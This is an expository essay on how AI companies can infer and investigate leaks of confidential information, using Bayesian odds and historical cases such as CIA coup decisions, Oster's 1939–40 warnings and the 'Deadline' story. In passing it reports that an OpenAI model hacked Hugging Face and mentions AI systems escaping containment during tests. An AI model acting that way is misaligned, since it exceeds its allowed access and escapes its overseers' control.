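# Detecting information leaks inside AI development organisations

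## What a leak is and what evidence of one looks like

A leak occurs when an insider passes confidential information, intentionally or not, to someone not authorised to have it. Organisations often learn of one indirectly, when a journalist, rival or trader acts as if they knew something that was never public. Someone inside then has to infer from that behaviour first that there was a leak, then how it happened, and perhaps who was responsible. Much of the scholarship concerns governments, which have long hunted leakers. AI companies now have the same problem, and people can lose their jobs over it. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, as Khushi reported in *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*. The three deny having been the source of a news article about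 OpenAI's model Astra.

### Leaks and their lookalikes

The legal scholar Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, found no settled definition of a leak among academics or journalists. His working definition is a targeted disclosure of confidential information by a government insider to the press, outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity. That is too narrow for a company, because a secret that reaches a competitor can do more harm than one that reaches a reporter, and an engineer who says too much at a conference dinner isn't thinking about anonymity. The entry in IADC Lexicon's *Data Leakage*, copied from a US government glossary as it stood in 2015, covers any unauthorised movement of sensitive information to a party not authorised to have it. This is too broad, since it would include a burglar stealing a hard drive. The definition at the top still requires an insider,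 but not the press or an expectation of anonymity.

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a piece of information, such as an employee, contractor, evaluator, investor or board member. Everyone else is an outsider to that information. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also counts vendors, custodians, repair staff and anyone who had access in the past as insiders. Including past access makes sense because researchers who resign still remember what they learned. A leak can also be accidental, as in CISA's example of an employee who mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor.

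In an intrusion, by contrast, an outsider takes the information and no insider hands it over. The distinction is harder to draw when an insider's mistake gives the outsider access. CISA counts an employee who clicks on a malicious link as an accidental insider threat, but an outsider then copies the files, so anyone trying to work out how the information got out would do better to call it an intrusion.

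Information can also leak by accident without anyone sending it. In March 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that anyone who knew how to request them could access close to 3,000 unpublished files belonging to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company's web publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. The files included details of a model that Anthropic described as the most capable it had trained so far. Anthropic blamed human error in the system's configuration, so this leak, like the mistyped email, came from an insider's mistake.

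Four weeks later Fortune (2026) covered a different breach, in which an online group gained unauthorised access to the Mythos model itself. The group's access alone doesn't show whether this was a leak, where someone with legitimate access let the group in, or an intrusion, where the group found its own way in.

Some disclosures that look like leaks have the approval of the people in charge. Pozen calls these plants. He describes a spectrum from a president deliberately sharing a secret to a low-level employee who steals documents she was never meant to see and gives them to a reporter. Most anonymous disclosures, he argues, fall somewhere in between. In these "pleaks", as he calls them, a senior official talks to the press and her superiors tolerate the habit, but nobody cleared what she said this time. To place a disclosure on the spectrum, he asks how close the speaker is to the president,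 how well the disclosure fits what the president wants, and whether the president would accept that official disclosing it in that way. The questions work tolerably well with "chief executive" in place of "president", although Pozen studied national security secrets and says only that some of his arguments may carry over to other institutions. They are worth asking early, because investigators could otherwise spend a month interviewing engineers about a story that the head of communications placed.

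An outsider may also be right without a leak, for example by working out from past release dates that a new model is due in the spring. The guess probability is the chance that an outsider would have arrived at an item without inside help. It may be quite high for the broad outlines of a product plan.

### Whether it got out, how, and from whom

Investigators often merge three questions: whether the information got out, how it got out (the route), and which person or system was the source (attribution). The route may be a leak, but it may also be an intrusion, a listening device, accidental publication, a supplier or an AI tool. An investigator can be certain that a secret is out while having no idea of the source.

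If a rival had found the Anthropic files first and kept quiet, Anthropic would have seen a competitor that seemed to know its plans, and would have been right to conclude that something had got out. It would also have had obvious suspects, because by its own account customers with early access were already testing the model. But since there was no leaker, investigating those customers would have turned up nothing or, worse, an innocent customer who looked guilty.

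Investigators may fail to identify a leaker even when there is one. Pozen cites FBI figures showing that between 2005 and 2009 the Bureau opened investigations into 26 leaks referred by the intelligence agencies and identified suspects in 14. He takes this as evidence that leakers are easier to catch than officials like to claim, but notes that the FBI presumably avoids cases it expects to go nowhere, which would raise its success rate. Identifying a suspect also doesn't prove who the source was. Investigations don't always fail for lack of clues. FBI records obtained by a journalist show that the Bureau abandoned numerous leak investigations because the agency whose secret had leaked failed to cooperate.

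### What AI companies keep secret, and who else knows it

The most obvious secret is a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Because they are a discrete digital object, a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. Know-how is harder to guard because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques, methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. Across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival a year behind that obtained all of a company's insights would gain the equivalent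 of nearly three times as much computing power. Someone with the weights can also work out some of the techniques behind them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for an adversary to obtain insights. The experts they consulted rated the human ones, such as recruiting a source or exploiting weak procedures, as highly feasible for adversaries at every level of capability. The study also treats employees who accidentally reveal information in casual talk or conference presentations as a major risk. Leaks in casual talk are hard to detect because they don't leave the kind of record that copying a large file usually does.

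Companies also keep quiet, at least for a time, about release plans, including cancellations, and about incidents, such as an AI system escaping containment during a test. These secrets contain very little information, so one such as a release date can be leaked in a text message.

The access set for an item is all the people and systems that could have known it at a given time, and employees are only part of it. For some items it includes cloud providers. In October 2023 OpenAI said that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models to nobody outside the company except its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The statement is old, but it put Microsoft in the access set for what OpenAI held most closely. The access set can also include outside evaluators. After an OpenAI model hacked the AI firm Hugging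 Face in 2026, OpenAI opened its offices for six days to a team from METR, a safety nonprofit, which had also brought in someone from Redwood Research on contract. The visitors came to examine the models' behaviour, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. A firm that sells training data knows what its customer is buying, and may infer from the order what the next model should be good at. Investors may hear about finances and plans before the public does.

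Access sets grow as a product nears release. An interviewee told Fortune that Mythos was bound to reach someone unauthorised, because each addition to the group with access made that more likely. In the final week before release, the access set for the release date may therefore differ greatly from the one for the model's training method, so an investigator needs a separate list for each.

### Documents, facts and actions

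From outside, the investigator usually sees a copied document, a reported fact, or an action that makes sense only if the actor knew the leaked information.

A copied document is the strongest evidence that information got out. Once the investigator has ruled out forgery, the probability that someone produced two pages of a draft announcement by guessing is practically zero. A draft number, or a margin comment that only some recipients saw, can also give clues to the document's history. But a copied document doesn't prove that an insider handed it over. Fortune's journalists had genuine Anthropic documents because of a default setting.

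A reported fact is stronger evidence of a leak when it is more specific. "The company is working on a stronger coding model" is true of every large AI developer, so it doesn't show that anyone had inside access. An internal codename together with a launch date is better evidence. Reporters also assemble stories from fragments, and Pozen points out that when enough people have each contributed a little, it may be hard to say that any one of them was the source. It helps the investigator that the journalist usually knows who the source was, though the journalist may not tell.

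Actions are the hardest evidence to interpret because there is no text to compare and no claim to check. A rival might bring forward a launch, a trader might buy shares the day before an announcement, or a recruiter might ring exactly the four people whose project has just lost its funding. An action shows at most that the actor believed something, and people act on hunches, on rumour and for reasons of their own. To show that an action makes sense only if the actor knew confidential information, an investigator has to list the other reasons the actor might have had and show that they don't explain it. Still, an action can reveal knowledge that the actor would never admit to, and it may be the only sign of a leak.

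### Prior odds, likelihood ratios and a worked example

Since so few signs are conclusive, it helps to work out how much each one should change the probability of a leak. Bayes' rule does this, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9.

Let K be the hypothesis that a rival knew a secret, and E the new evidence. The prior probability, P(K), is how likely the hypothesis was before the evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. By the usual form of Bayes' rule, P(K | E) equals P(E | K) × P(K) / P(E), and the same holds with "not K" in place of K. Divide one equation by the other and P(E), which is awkward to estimate, cancels:

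P(K | E) / P(not K | E) = (P(K) / P(not K)) × (P(E | K) / P(E | not K))

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. A company plans to release a model on a Thursday, and a rival releases its own on the Wednesday. Beforehand, the company's security team would have put the chance that the rival knew the date at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. The team thinks that a rival who knew would pick the day before 60 per cent of the time, and that a rival who didn't know would pick it 5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12, so the posterior odds are 12 to 9, a probability of about 57 per cent.

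Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would know in 100, and 60 of those would end in a Wednesday launch. It wouldn't know in the other 900, but 45 of those would end in a Wednesday launch by coincidence. So the rival would have known in 60 of the 105 Wednesday launches.

The result depends heavily on the prior. The same launch would raise a prior of 1 per cent to only 11 per cent, but a prior of 30 per cent to 84 per cent. People who disagree about a suspicion may therefore agree entirely about the evidence and differ only in their priors. Arguments about priors can also be mistaken for evidence. The same interviewee told Fortune that if an online group had got into Mythos, China already had. The group's success is a reason to think the defences were weak, and so to set a higher prior, but it is not a trace of anything China did.

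Suppose next that the team finds a post from the rival's chief executive, a week before the launch, hinting at big news. Chief executives hint at big news before most launches, so say the chance of such a post is 80 per cent whether or not the rival knew. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the post doesn't change the probability that the rival knew. In the 1,000 situations, taken before anyone looks at the launch date, the post appears in 80 of the 100 where the rival knew and 720 of the 900 where it did not. The rival therefore knew in 80 of the 800 situations with a post, which is the 10 per cent the team started with. "Consistent with a leak" is a phrase to distrust because it covers P(E | K) but leaves out P(E | not K).

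If an observation would raise the suspicion of a leak, its absence must lower it. Had the rival launched on another day, the likelihood ratio would have been 40/95, and the 10 per cent probability would have dropped to about 4 per cent. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when each piece of evidence adds something new given the hypothesis, so five newspaper reports of the Wednesday launch count as one piece of evidence.

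The 57 per cent is the probability that the rival knew the date, whether through a leak or some other way. A rival that read the date in an unsecured database would be just as likely to launch on the Wednesday as one that heard it from an employee, so the launch has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two routes. If the team thought beforehand that a rival that knew the date had a 50 per cent chance of having learned it through a leak, it should still think so, which puts the probability of a leak at about 29 per cent. To change that 50 per cent, the team would need evidence that distinguishes between the routes, such as server logs showing whether anyone outside the company had fetched the file.

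## When outsiders act on a plan that was never carried out

Companies often drop plans, usually without telling anyone outside that the plans existed. If an outsider acts as if one of these plans were about to go ahead, that is decent evidence that the plan leaked. Coincidence is a less likely explanation here than when a rival launches a day before the company, because that rival may simply have been ready to launch.

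Take an invented case. In January an AI lab decides to cut the price of its coding model by 40 per cent on 1 March. In early February a rival starts offering large coding customers a 40 per cent discount if they sign a one-year contract before 1 March. On 20 February the lab drops the price cut because a shipment of chips is late and it couldn't serve the extra demand. It never announced the cut. Someone at the lab then hears about the rival's offer and suspects a leak. The argument goes:

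1. The rival's offer fits the planned price cut.
2. The rival would hardly have made that offer otherwise.
3. The plan never became visible outside the lab.
4. So the rival's knowledge of the plan came from inside the lab.

### Where the argument can fail

Almost any act fits a vague plan. If the lab had only decided to "compete harder on price", every discount in the industry would match. Here the size of the discount, the date and the type of customer all match, which is much stronger evidence. But investigators risk deciding what counts as a match after seeing what the rival did. They should instead take the dated plan, write down what an informed rival would probably do about it, and only then look at the rival's behaviour.

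To judge whether the rival would have made the offer anyway, the lab needs to know how the rival normally behaves. Perhaps it offers discounts every February because its financial quarter ends that month, which would explain the deadline. Perhaps chip rental prices have fallen by 40 per cent, and both companies calculated the same new price from that public figure. Three matching details are weak evidence of a leak if one ordinary fact explains them all.

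The lab may also be wrong to think the plan was invisible to outsiders. A price cut takes preparation even if nobody announces it. Engineers change the billing system, the sales team asks a few customers how much more they would buy at a lower price, and a cloud company that resells the model may need notice. The number of traces depends on when the lab dropped the plan, from almost none if it did so in the meeting where somebody first proposed the cut to perhaps dozens if it did so nine days before the cut was due.

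Even if all this holds up, the plan may have got out by some route other than a leak, so the probabilities below cover every route.

### Why a dropped plan is better evidence than an executed one

If the lab had gone ahead with the price cut, the rival could have arrived at the same offer innocently in several ways. It could have noticed the lab's preparations in their final, busiest days. It could have read the announcement, and we couldn't rule this out without a record of exactly when the rival first made its offer. It could also have predicted the cut from public facts. Labs tend to carry out the plans that circumstances favour, so a rival forecasting from those circumstances is more likely to predict a plan that goes ahead than one that the lab drops.

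Outsiders can't have seen a dropped plan carried out or read an announcement of it, and a good forecaster would have been less likely to expect it than one that went ahead. The invented numbers for the price cut show how much this matters. The prior probability that the plan leaked is 2 per cent, or odds of 2 to 98. If it leaked, there is a 0.3 chance that the rival makes an offer like this one. If it didn't, the chance is 0.003, which covers a lucky guess and every other innocent reason. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.003, or 100, so the posterior odds are 200 to 98, a probability of about 67 per cent.

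If the plan had been carried out and the chance of an innocent match were 0.03 instead of 0.003, with everything else unchanged, the likelihood ratio would fall to 10, the odds to 20 to 98, and the probability of a leak to about 17 per cent. Out of 10,000 plans, 200 would leak, and 60 of those would lead to a matching offer. The 9,800 that stayed secret would produce about 29 matching offers if the lab had dropped them all, and about 294 if it had carried them all out.

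The 0.003 is the weak point in this calculation, because nobody has observed a rival over enough comparable quarters to measure how often it makes such an offer by chance. If the true figure is 0.01, which most people would struggle to tell apart from 0.003, the probability that the plan got out is 38 per cent. The result also depends on how many moves the lab checked. Suppose it compared the dropped plan with ten different moves by rivals, each with a 0.003 chance of matching innocently. The chance that at least one matches is then about 0.03, and the probability that the plan got out falls to about 18 per cent, which removes nearly all the extra evidential value of the plan having been dropped.

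The figure for an executed plan can also be higher than 17 per cent if the lab can prove that the rival made its offer before preparations began. Neither the execution nor the announcement can then explain the offer, and the only innocent explanation left is a good forecast. Economists rely on this kind of timing when they look for secret information in share prices.

### Share prices after secret decisions to stage a coup

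Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, asked whether investors knew about top-secret decisions to overthrow foreign governments. They took a list of CIA operations and kept the attempts at regime change whose planning documents are now public and whose target government had expropriated a publicly traded company. The company stood to regain its property if the coup succeeded. This left five countries and 22 secret decisions between 1952 and 1973. Most were approvals or grants of money, and some were cancellations, which the economists counted as bad news for the company. The 22 also included the killing of Patrice Lumumba, who had recently been the Congo's prime minister. His death stayed secret for almost a month.

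If a decision had stayed secret, the company's share price should not have reacted to it. Dube and colleagues took the daily return on each company's shares and removed the part explained by four market-wide factors. They then tested whether the rest was unusually high from the day of each decision. They scaled the effect by exposure, the value of the expropriated assets as a share of the company's market value. For a company with 100 per cent exposure, an authorisation raised the share price by 9.4 per cent over 4 days and 13.4 per cent over 16. No company in the sample was that exposed. Average exposure was 17.9 per cent, so a typical company gained less than 2 per cent in the first four days, too little to stand out to anyone following the share price at the time.

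Much of the study tests other explanations for the rise. Dube and colleagues found no upward trend in the 20 days before a decision. When they moved the dates by between 5 and 40 days in either direction, the effect disappeared. Similar companies in the same industries, with nothing to gain from the coup, showed no effect either. When they excluded every day on which the New York Times had mentioned both the country and its leader, the four-day effect rose to 12.5 per cent. Because there were only 22 decisions, they also counted how many were followed by a return above the usual median, and found 18. If the decisions made no difference to prices, this would happen about 0.35 per cent of the time, though that figure isn't the probability that nobody knew about the decisions.

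The results vary a lot by country. The returns in the table are for a fully exposed company over four days.

| Country | Secret decisions | Decisions about operations later cancelled | Four-day return | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 3 | 0 | 7.4% | Yes |
| Guatemala | 4 | 2 | 16.5% | Yes |
| Congo | 5 | 4 | 22.7% | Only at the 10% level |
| Chile | 4 | 0 | 1.7% | No |
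| Cuba | 6 | 3 | −1.4% | No |

Dube and colleagues give two possible reasons for the lack of an effect in Cuba, and can't rule out either. Investors may already have assumed a coup was coming, because American hostility was so open and the press so well informed. President Kennedy is supposed to have complained that Castro didn't need spies in the United States because he could read the newspaper. Or investors may have expected the operation to fail. The first explanation fits the argument well, because a secret approval isn't news if the plan is already visible. But with only five countries, it is easy to find a plausible explanation for the one that doesn't fit.

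#### The operations that were called off

The sample includes coups that never happened. The director of the CIA approved PBFortune, a plan to overthrow President Arbenz of Guatemala, on 18 August 1952, and the agency halted it on 8 October. Dube and colleagues classify nine of the 22 decisions as part of operations that were later cancelled, in Guatemala, the Congo and Cuba. The effect for these nine was larger than in the full sample. It was 13.4 per cent over 4 days and 19.7 per cent over 16, though the 16-day figure is quite imprecise. In a separate analysis of only the decisions to scale back or cancel, the share price of a fully exposed company fell by 11.7 per cent within four days.

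This result appears to fit the argument from dropped plans, since investors reacted to decisions that led to nothing they could have observed, but the evidence from the individual operations is less clear. Operation Mongoose, the cancelled Cuban operation, shows no effect, so the result has to come from the Congo and Guatemala in 1952. In the Congo, a lot was happening in public at the same time. The Belgian plan against Lumumba began on 12 September 1960, and two days later the army chief, Mobutu, seized power. Belgium called the plan off in October, the day after Mobutu's troops had surrounded Lumumba's house. When Dube and colleagues control for public events and press coverage, the Congo estimate drops from 22.7 to 12.0 per cent and is no longer clearly different from zero.

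The two remaining decisions, both from 1952, were about Guatemala. Three of the four Guatemalan decisions were followed by four-day returns in the top tenth of the usual range, so at least one of these two was. This is suggestive, but by definition one four-day period in ten has returns that high.

The CIA also revived PBFortune, approving a new plan in December 1953, and Arbenz fell in June 1954. Lumumba's enemies killed him in January 1961, after both the Belgians and the Americans had cancelled their operations. An investor who had a hunch in August 1952 that Washington would eventually act against Arbenz, and so bought shares in United Fruit, which owned land in Guatemala, was right. Mongoose is the only cancelled operation whose target stayed in power, and the only one with no effect on share prices. I would therefore put more weight on the timing of the price rises across the whole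 sample than on the cancelled coups, although a hunch does not explain why the buying should start just after an approval.

#### Companies that helped with the planning

Another explanation for the price rises is that the companies were part of the planning. The CIA's deputy director in 1952 had once sat on United Fruit's board. Kermit Roosevelt, a CIA officer who met with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later claimed that the company had proposed the first plan for the coup in Iran. The Belgian minister behind the plan against Lumumba was the nephew of an administrator of Union Minière, the mining company that stood to gain.

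If officials deliberately briefed a company's managers, those managers were insiders, and any who bought shares because of what they heard misused the secret but didn't leak it. If one of them told a broker or a friend who wasn't authorised to know, that would be a leak. Dube and colleagues couldn't identify the buyers or the source, so they couldn't tell these cases apart.

The timing helps a little. A company that had only helped to devise a plan would have known about it for weeks or months, which wouldn't explain why its shares rose just after the approval. Somebody had to pass on the news of the approval itself. The price also kept climbing until about the sixteenth day, which could mean that the news spread from a few people to many, including some whom no official had meant to tell, or that a few well-briefed people bought slowly to avoid attention. The study is good evidence that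 secret decisions reached the market, but much weaker evidence that an official leaked them.

### Dating a leak by plan version

Organisations usually change a plan several times before dropping it, and the changes can show when the information leaked. Suppose the lab's first plan for the price cut, on 10 January, was 30 per cent from 15 March. On 24 January the lab changed it to 40 per cent from 1 March, and on 12 February it moved the date to 8 March. The rival's offer, first made on 5 February, has a 40 per cent discount and a deadline of 1 March. If the rival learned of the plan at all, it learned of the second version, some time between 24 January and 5 February.

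The start of that period is fairly firm, because nobody could have passed on the date before someone thought of it. People may have discussed 1 March for a week before the lab adopted it, though, so when the date first came up is worth checking. The rival's decision to keep its deadline after 12 February is harder to interpret. The source may have lost access or talked only once, or the rival may have already printed the contracts.

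In one well-documented historical case, we can compare warnings with versions of the plan. In the autumn of 1939, Hitler was preparing to attack in the West but kept postponing it. Citizendium's *Hans Oster* counts 29 changes of date. Oster, an officer in German military intelligence who wanted Hitler gone, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, Gijsbertus Sas, what he knew about each plan.

On 9 October Sas went to the Belgian embassy. According to *Extrait du Bulletin : Long prologue catastrophe 10 mai 1940* (Vanwelkenhuyzen, 2021), the Belgian attaché telegraphed Brussels that the German general staff was studying a march through Belgium that would avoid Holland. Stoddard writes that by November Oster expected the attack to come through both countries. A German investigator who obtained both messages without their dates could have guessed that the Belgian one came from an earlier stage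 of planning. The investigator could not have been sure, because Oster was piecing the plan together from briefings, and the briefing behind the Belgian message might simply not have mentioned Holland.

Dates are better evidence than routes because the orders that set them survive. On 7 November, Keitel (1939), the chief of the German high command, signed an order postponing the attack by three days. On 9 November Hitler postponed it again, to 19 November at the earliest. According to Citizendium, Oster also gave Sas the plans on 7 November. According to World War Two Daily's *November 10, 1939* (2016), a blog entry and so not the most reliable source, the Dutch flooded some land and cancelled army leave on 10 November because they expected an attack on the 12th. If that is right, the Dutch were acting on a date that had been dropped on 7 November, so their information had left Berlin by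 then, or at least came from someone who hadn't seen the new order. Few people had seen it, since there were only five copies and only officers could carry them.

But a German investigator would have had trouble using any of this, because the Dutch had another reason to be nervous. German agents had just carried out a kidnapping on Dutch soil, the Venlo incident, and the memoir in ibiblio's *The Venlo Incident* describes the Dutch public's painful surprise. A neutral country might well cancel leave after that, even without a warning from Berlin. The same blog attributes the alarm to both the kidnapping and Oster's date. Both would have led to precautions in the same few days, so an investigator couldn't use the timing to separate their effects.

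Matching dates helps even when a plan is eventually carried out. RealClearHistory's *End of Phoney War and Fall of France* (2017) says that Oster warned Sas on 3 May 1940, with the exact date of the invasion, and again on 9 May, the evening before it began. But the order that set the invasion for 10 May is dated 9 May, and on 7 May the high command had cancelled its orders of 6 May without setting a new date. On 3 May, Oster could have known at most the date planned at the time. An investigator who assumed that he had passed on the final date would look for the source among people who learned it on 9 May, six days after the first warning.

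### When nobody acts on the leak

Oster's warnings also show why the chance of a matching act is only 0.3 in the price-cut example, even if the rival knows everything. People who receive leaked information may not believe it. According to Vanwelkenhuyzen, the Belgians found it hard to believe that a German inside the state apparatus would betray so much, and they wondered whether the whole thing was a deception. Citizendium says that Dutch intelligence did not take the warning seriously. In *Majoor Sas en de struisvogels*, a review of a book about the affair, Meyers describes scepticism and even aversion towards Sas among the people he was trying to warn. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Belgians and Dutch also dismissed warnings from the Italian attaché in Berlin, the Italian foreign minister and a German diplomat who went to see the Belgian king.

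A rival's inaction is therefore only weak evidence that a plan didn't leak. With the numbers from the price cut, the absence of a matching offer lowers the probability of a leak from 2 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. If a rival would believe and use such information only 5 per cent of the time, the probability barely falls, to 1.9 per cent.

### After the cancellation

On 20 February the lab cancelled its planned price cut and told nobody outside. The rival's next move is a second piece of evidence about a leak, because the cancellation is also secret.

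Suppose the rival withdraws its offer on 24 February, five days before its own deadline. Assume that a rival that knew of the plan would do this 40 per cent of the time, because it might well hear about the cancellation too, and that a rival that never knew would do it 10 per cent of the time for reasons of its own. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the probability that the plan leaked from 67 to 89 per cent. The withdrawal also makes it more likely that the rival has a continuing source, because someone who copied a planning document in January couldn't have told it about a decision on 20 February. The falls in share prices after cancelled coups are similar evidence, and there are the same doubts about which operations produced them.

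If the rival carries on with its offer, the likelihood ratio is 60/90 and the probability falls from 67 to about 58 per cent. The probability doesn't fall further because an informed rival could have good reasons to carry on. It may have heard about the plan but nothing afterwards, as the Dutch apparently had when they prepared for 12 November after Hitler had moved the date. It may have heard of the cancellation and not believed it, or it may have already promised the discount to its customers and be unable to withdraw it. But the longer the rival keeps up an expensive offer with no sign of a price cut, and seems happy with it, the more likely it is that it wanted to make the offer all along.

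### Hedging, suspected leaks and pre-emption

A rival that doesn't know what the lab is planning may prepare for several possibilities. Investigators can test this explanation by looking at what else the rival prepared for and what its preparations would cost if the price cut never came. A promise to match any competitor's price costs nothing until a competitor cuts its price, so a cautious company might well offer one without inside knowledge. A 40 per cent discount for a year is a very expensive precaution. The Dutch precautions of November 1939 fall between these two, because flooding farmland is damaging, but a small neutral country next to Germany had reason to prepare for an invasion on any date. If hedging makes a match without a leak ten times as likely, at 0.03 instead of 0.003, the probability of a leak in the price-cut example returns to 17 per cent, even though the lab dropped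 the plan.

A prior of 2 per cent is too low if the lab dropped the plan because it thought the plan had leaked, since such plans will have leaked more often than others. The CIA, for example, halted PBFortune in October 1952 as it discovered potential leaks, according to the historical appendix by Dube and colleagues. How far to raise the prior depends on what caused the suspicion. If a journalist had rung the lab to ask about a price cut, that is separate evidence and the team should count it. If the lab became suspicious because of the rival's offer, raising the prior would count the offer twice. When a plan has leaked widely, it is also harder to tell who talked, since the rival may have heard it third-hand.

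The official reason for dropping a plan doesn't establish whether a leak contributed to the decision. On 10 January 1940 Hitler set the attack in the West for 17 January. The same day, a German military plane carrying papers about the attack came down in Belgium. On 13 January the high command postponed the attack again, and the order in Keitel's file gives the weather as the reason. The weather may have been the real reason, but every earlier order in the file that gives a reason for a delay also mentions it, so this one would probably have read the same whether or not the lost papers affected the decision. A company's minutes may be no more informative if they record that a launch was delayed "for operational reasons".

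The most awkward case is when the rival's move caused the lab to drop the plan. Suppose there was no problem with the chips, but the rival signed up the best coding customers in February and the lab decided that a price cut was no longer worth the money. This is weaker evidence of a leak than the strong case at the start, although both appear to involve a dropped plan that a rival acted on. Here the plan was still live when the rival moved, and circumstances may have favoured it, so a rival reasoning from public facts could easily have had the same idea first. Every such coincidence would also make the lab drop a plan. The probability of an innocent match is therefore nearer the 0.03 for an executed plan, and the probability that the plan got out is nearer 17 per cent than 67. To tell which case it is in, the lab has to find out when it decided to drop the price cut, whether the people who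 decided had already heard about the rival's offer, and whether they would have gone ahead without that offer.

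## How outsiders can know a secret without an insider telling them

In the price-cut example, the lab ended up 67 per cent sure that its plan had got out by some route. If deliberate or careless insiders account for half of that, the probability of a leak is about 34 per cent. Even though the offer matched the plan's size, date and type of customer, the odds are roughly two to one that no insider told the rival anything.

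The figure of one half is also invented, and it holds only if each route was equally likely to bring the plan to this particular rival. A stranger who breaks into a server may not care about coding discounts, whereas an employee who tells a friend at the rival passes the plan directly to that company. Still, a lab that starts by interviewing employees is testing the less likely hypothesis first, and it can check many of the alternatives without accusing anyone.

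### Working it out from public facts

In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Deadline", a short story by Cleve Cartmill about a bomb made from uranium-235. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, was 16 months from its first test. In the story, scientists have separated pounds of the isotope but haven't brought it together, because they aren't sure the reaction would stop once it started. Agents from the project's security division went to ask Cartmill and his editor, John Campbell, where the idea had come from (Berger, 1984).

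They had some reason to ask. The previous June the Office of Censorship had told thousands of publications and radio stations to avoid any mention of uranium or atomic fission, according to Bunk, so a story about both stood out. Cartmill's address was a much worse reason for suspicion. He lived in Manhattan Beach, California, and in a column quoted in Boing Boing's *Science fiction writers implicated in vast A-bomb conspiracy, 1944* (2008), Robert Silverberg remarks, perhaps not quite seriously, that the link to the Manhattan Project was too obvious to overlook. The officer on the case asked for surveillance of Cartmill. But a source inside the project was no more likely to confide in someone from Manhattan Beach than in someone from the next town, so the address had a likelihood ratio of 1.

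The inquiry spread to acquaintances of Campbell and Cartmill, including Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, according to WordDisk's *Deadline (science fiction story)*. The authorities eventually seem to have accepted that the story came from unclassified sources, though they asked Campbell to print nothing more about nuclear technology during the war. SF Encyclopedia's *Cartmill, Cleve* says Campbell had told them the truth, and Cartmill had used only what he could find in public libraries.

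Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, points out that people were publicly discussing chain reactions within months of the discovery of fission, and that atomic bombs were a staple of science journalism and science fiction by the early 1940s. Heinlein published a story about a secret project to build a uranium-235 bomb in May 1941, two years before the censors' memo.

The story's mistakes also suggested that Cartmill had worked from published material rather than from an insider. He was right that the key problem was separating uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, but his bomb would not have worked, as Benford (1995) notes. Someone reasoning from public sources will tend to be right where those sources are right and to go wrong on what they don't cover. The mistakes don't prove that there was no leak, because the project kept many of its workers ignorant of one another's jobs. An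 engineer who leaked from a separation plant might have known no more about the bomb's design than Cartmill did.

A company can test directly whether outsiders could have worked out a secret for themselves. The lab in the price-cut example could give ten outside analysts the public facts as they stood in early February, tell them nothing about the plan, and ask what prices they would have expected by the spring. If three of them predict a cut of about 40 per cent from the start of March, the chance of an innocent match is far higher than 0.003. If none does, the lab has learned much less. The true chance could still be as high as 26 per cent, because ten analysts who each had that chance of predicting the cut would all miss it about 5 per cent of the time. To support a figure of 0.003 in the same way, the lab would need about a thousand analysts, none of whom predicted the cut.

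Clearing Cartmill did not show that the bomb was still a secret, because the Soviet Union's spies had no reason to publish what they knew in a magazine. Officials on the project believed that no substantial espionage had succeeded, according to a Federation of American Scientists account of the project's official history, but they were mistaken.

### Watching the preparations

On 13 March 1944 the Cleveland Press ran an article by John Raper about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico, where he had been on holiday. He named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, described the armed guards at the gate, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge, and passed on reports of tremendous explosions. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, reprints the whole article and considers it the worst press disclosure of the project.

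The head of security at Los Alamos didn't think he could have prevented the column. He thought Raper, a visiting columnist, had combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. Thousands of construction workers from the area had been on the site, and its staff shopped in town. Some of the gossip may have started with a careless worker, which would make it a leak by the definition used here, but it had no traceable source by the time it reached Raper.

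The article supports this explanation. Most of what Raper got right could be seen or heard from nearby or found in a reference book. He could only offer local theories about the site's purpose: poison gas, explosives and a beam that would stop aircraft engines in mid-air. He also placed Los Alamos 53 miles east of Santa Fe, but it is 35 miles north-west. An informant who worked there would hardly have made that mistake. In the same month, Cartmill identified the purpose of the work but not its location.

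Campbell is also said to have worked out the location, after noticing how many of his subscribers had moved to the Los Alamos area. WordDisk's article gives no source for this, so it may be a legend, but the method is plausible. A magazine's address list isn't a secret, and nobody planning the laboratory would have thought to protect it.

During the Vietnam War, the enemy often seemed to know about American air raids beforehand, and spies or broken codes were the obvious suspects. In 1966 and 1967, a military study codenamed Purple Dragon followed missions step by step, from planning to landing, and found that ordinary routines were revealing a lot. For example, B-52 bombers shared the sky with civilian aircraft, so their flight plans went to civil air traffic controllers in the region before the raid. A search for a traitor would not have found this, because the people filing the flight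 plans were doing their jobs.

The lab can do the same with its price cut by listing each step people took under the plan, its date, and who outside could have seen it. The rival first made its offer on 5 February. If the engineers changed the billing system on 10 February and the sales team first called a customer on the 12th, both steps came too late to explain the offer. If the lab notified a cloud reseller on 28 January, that notice could explain it.

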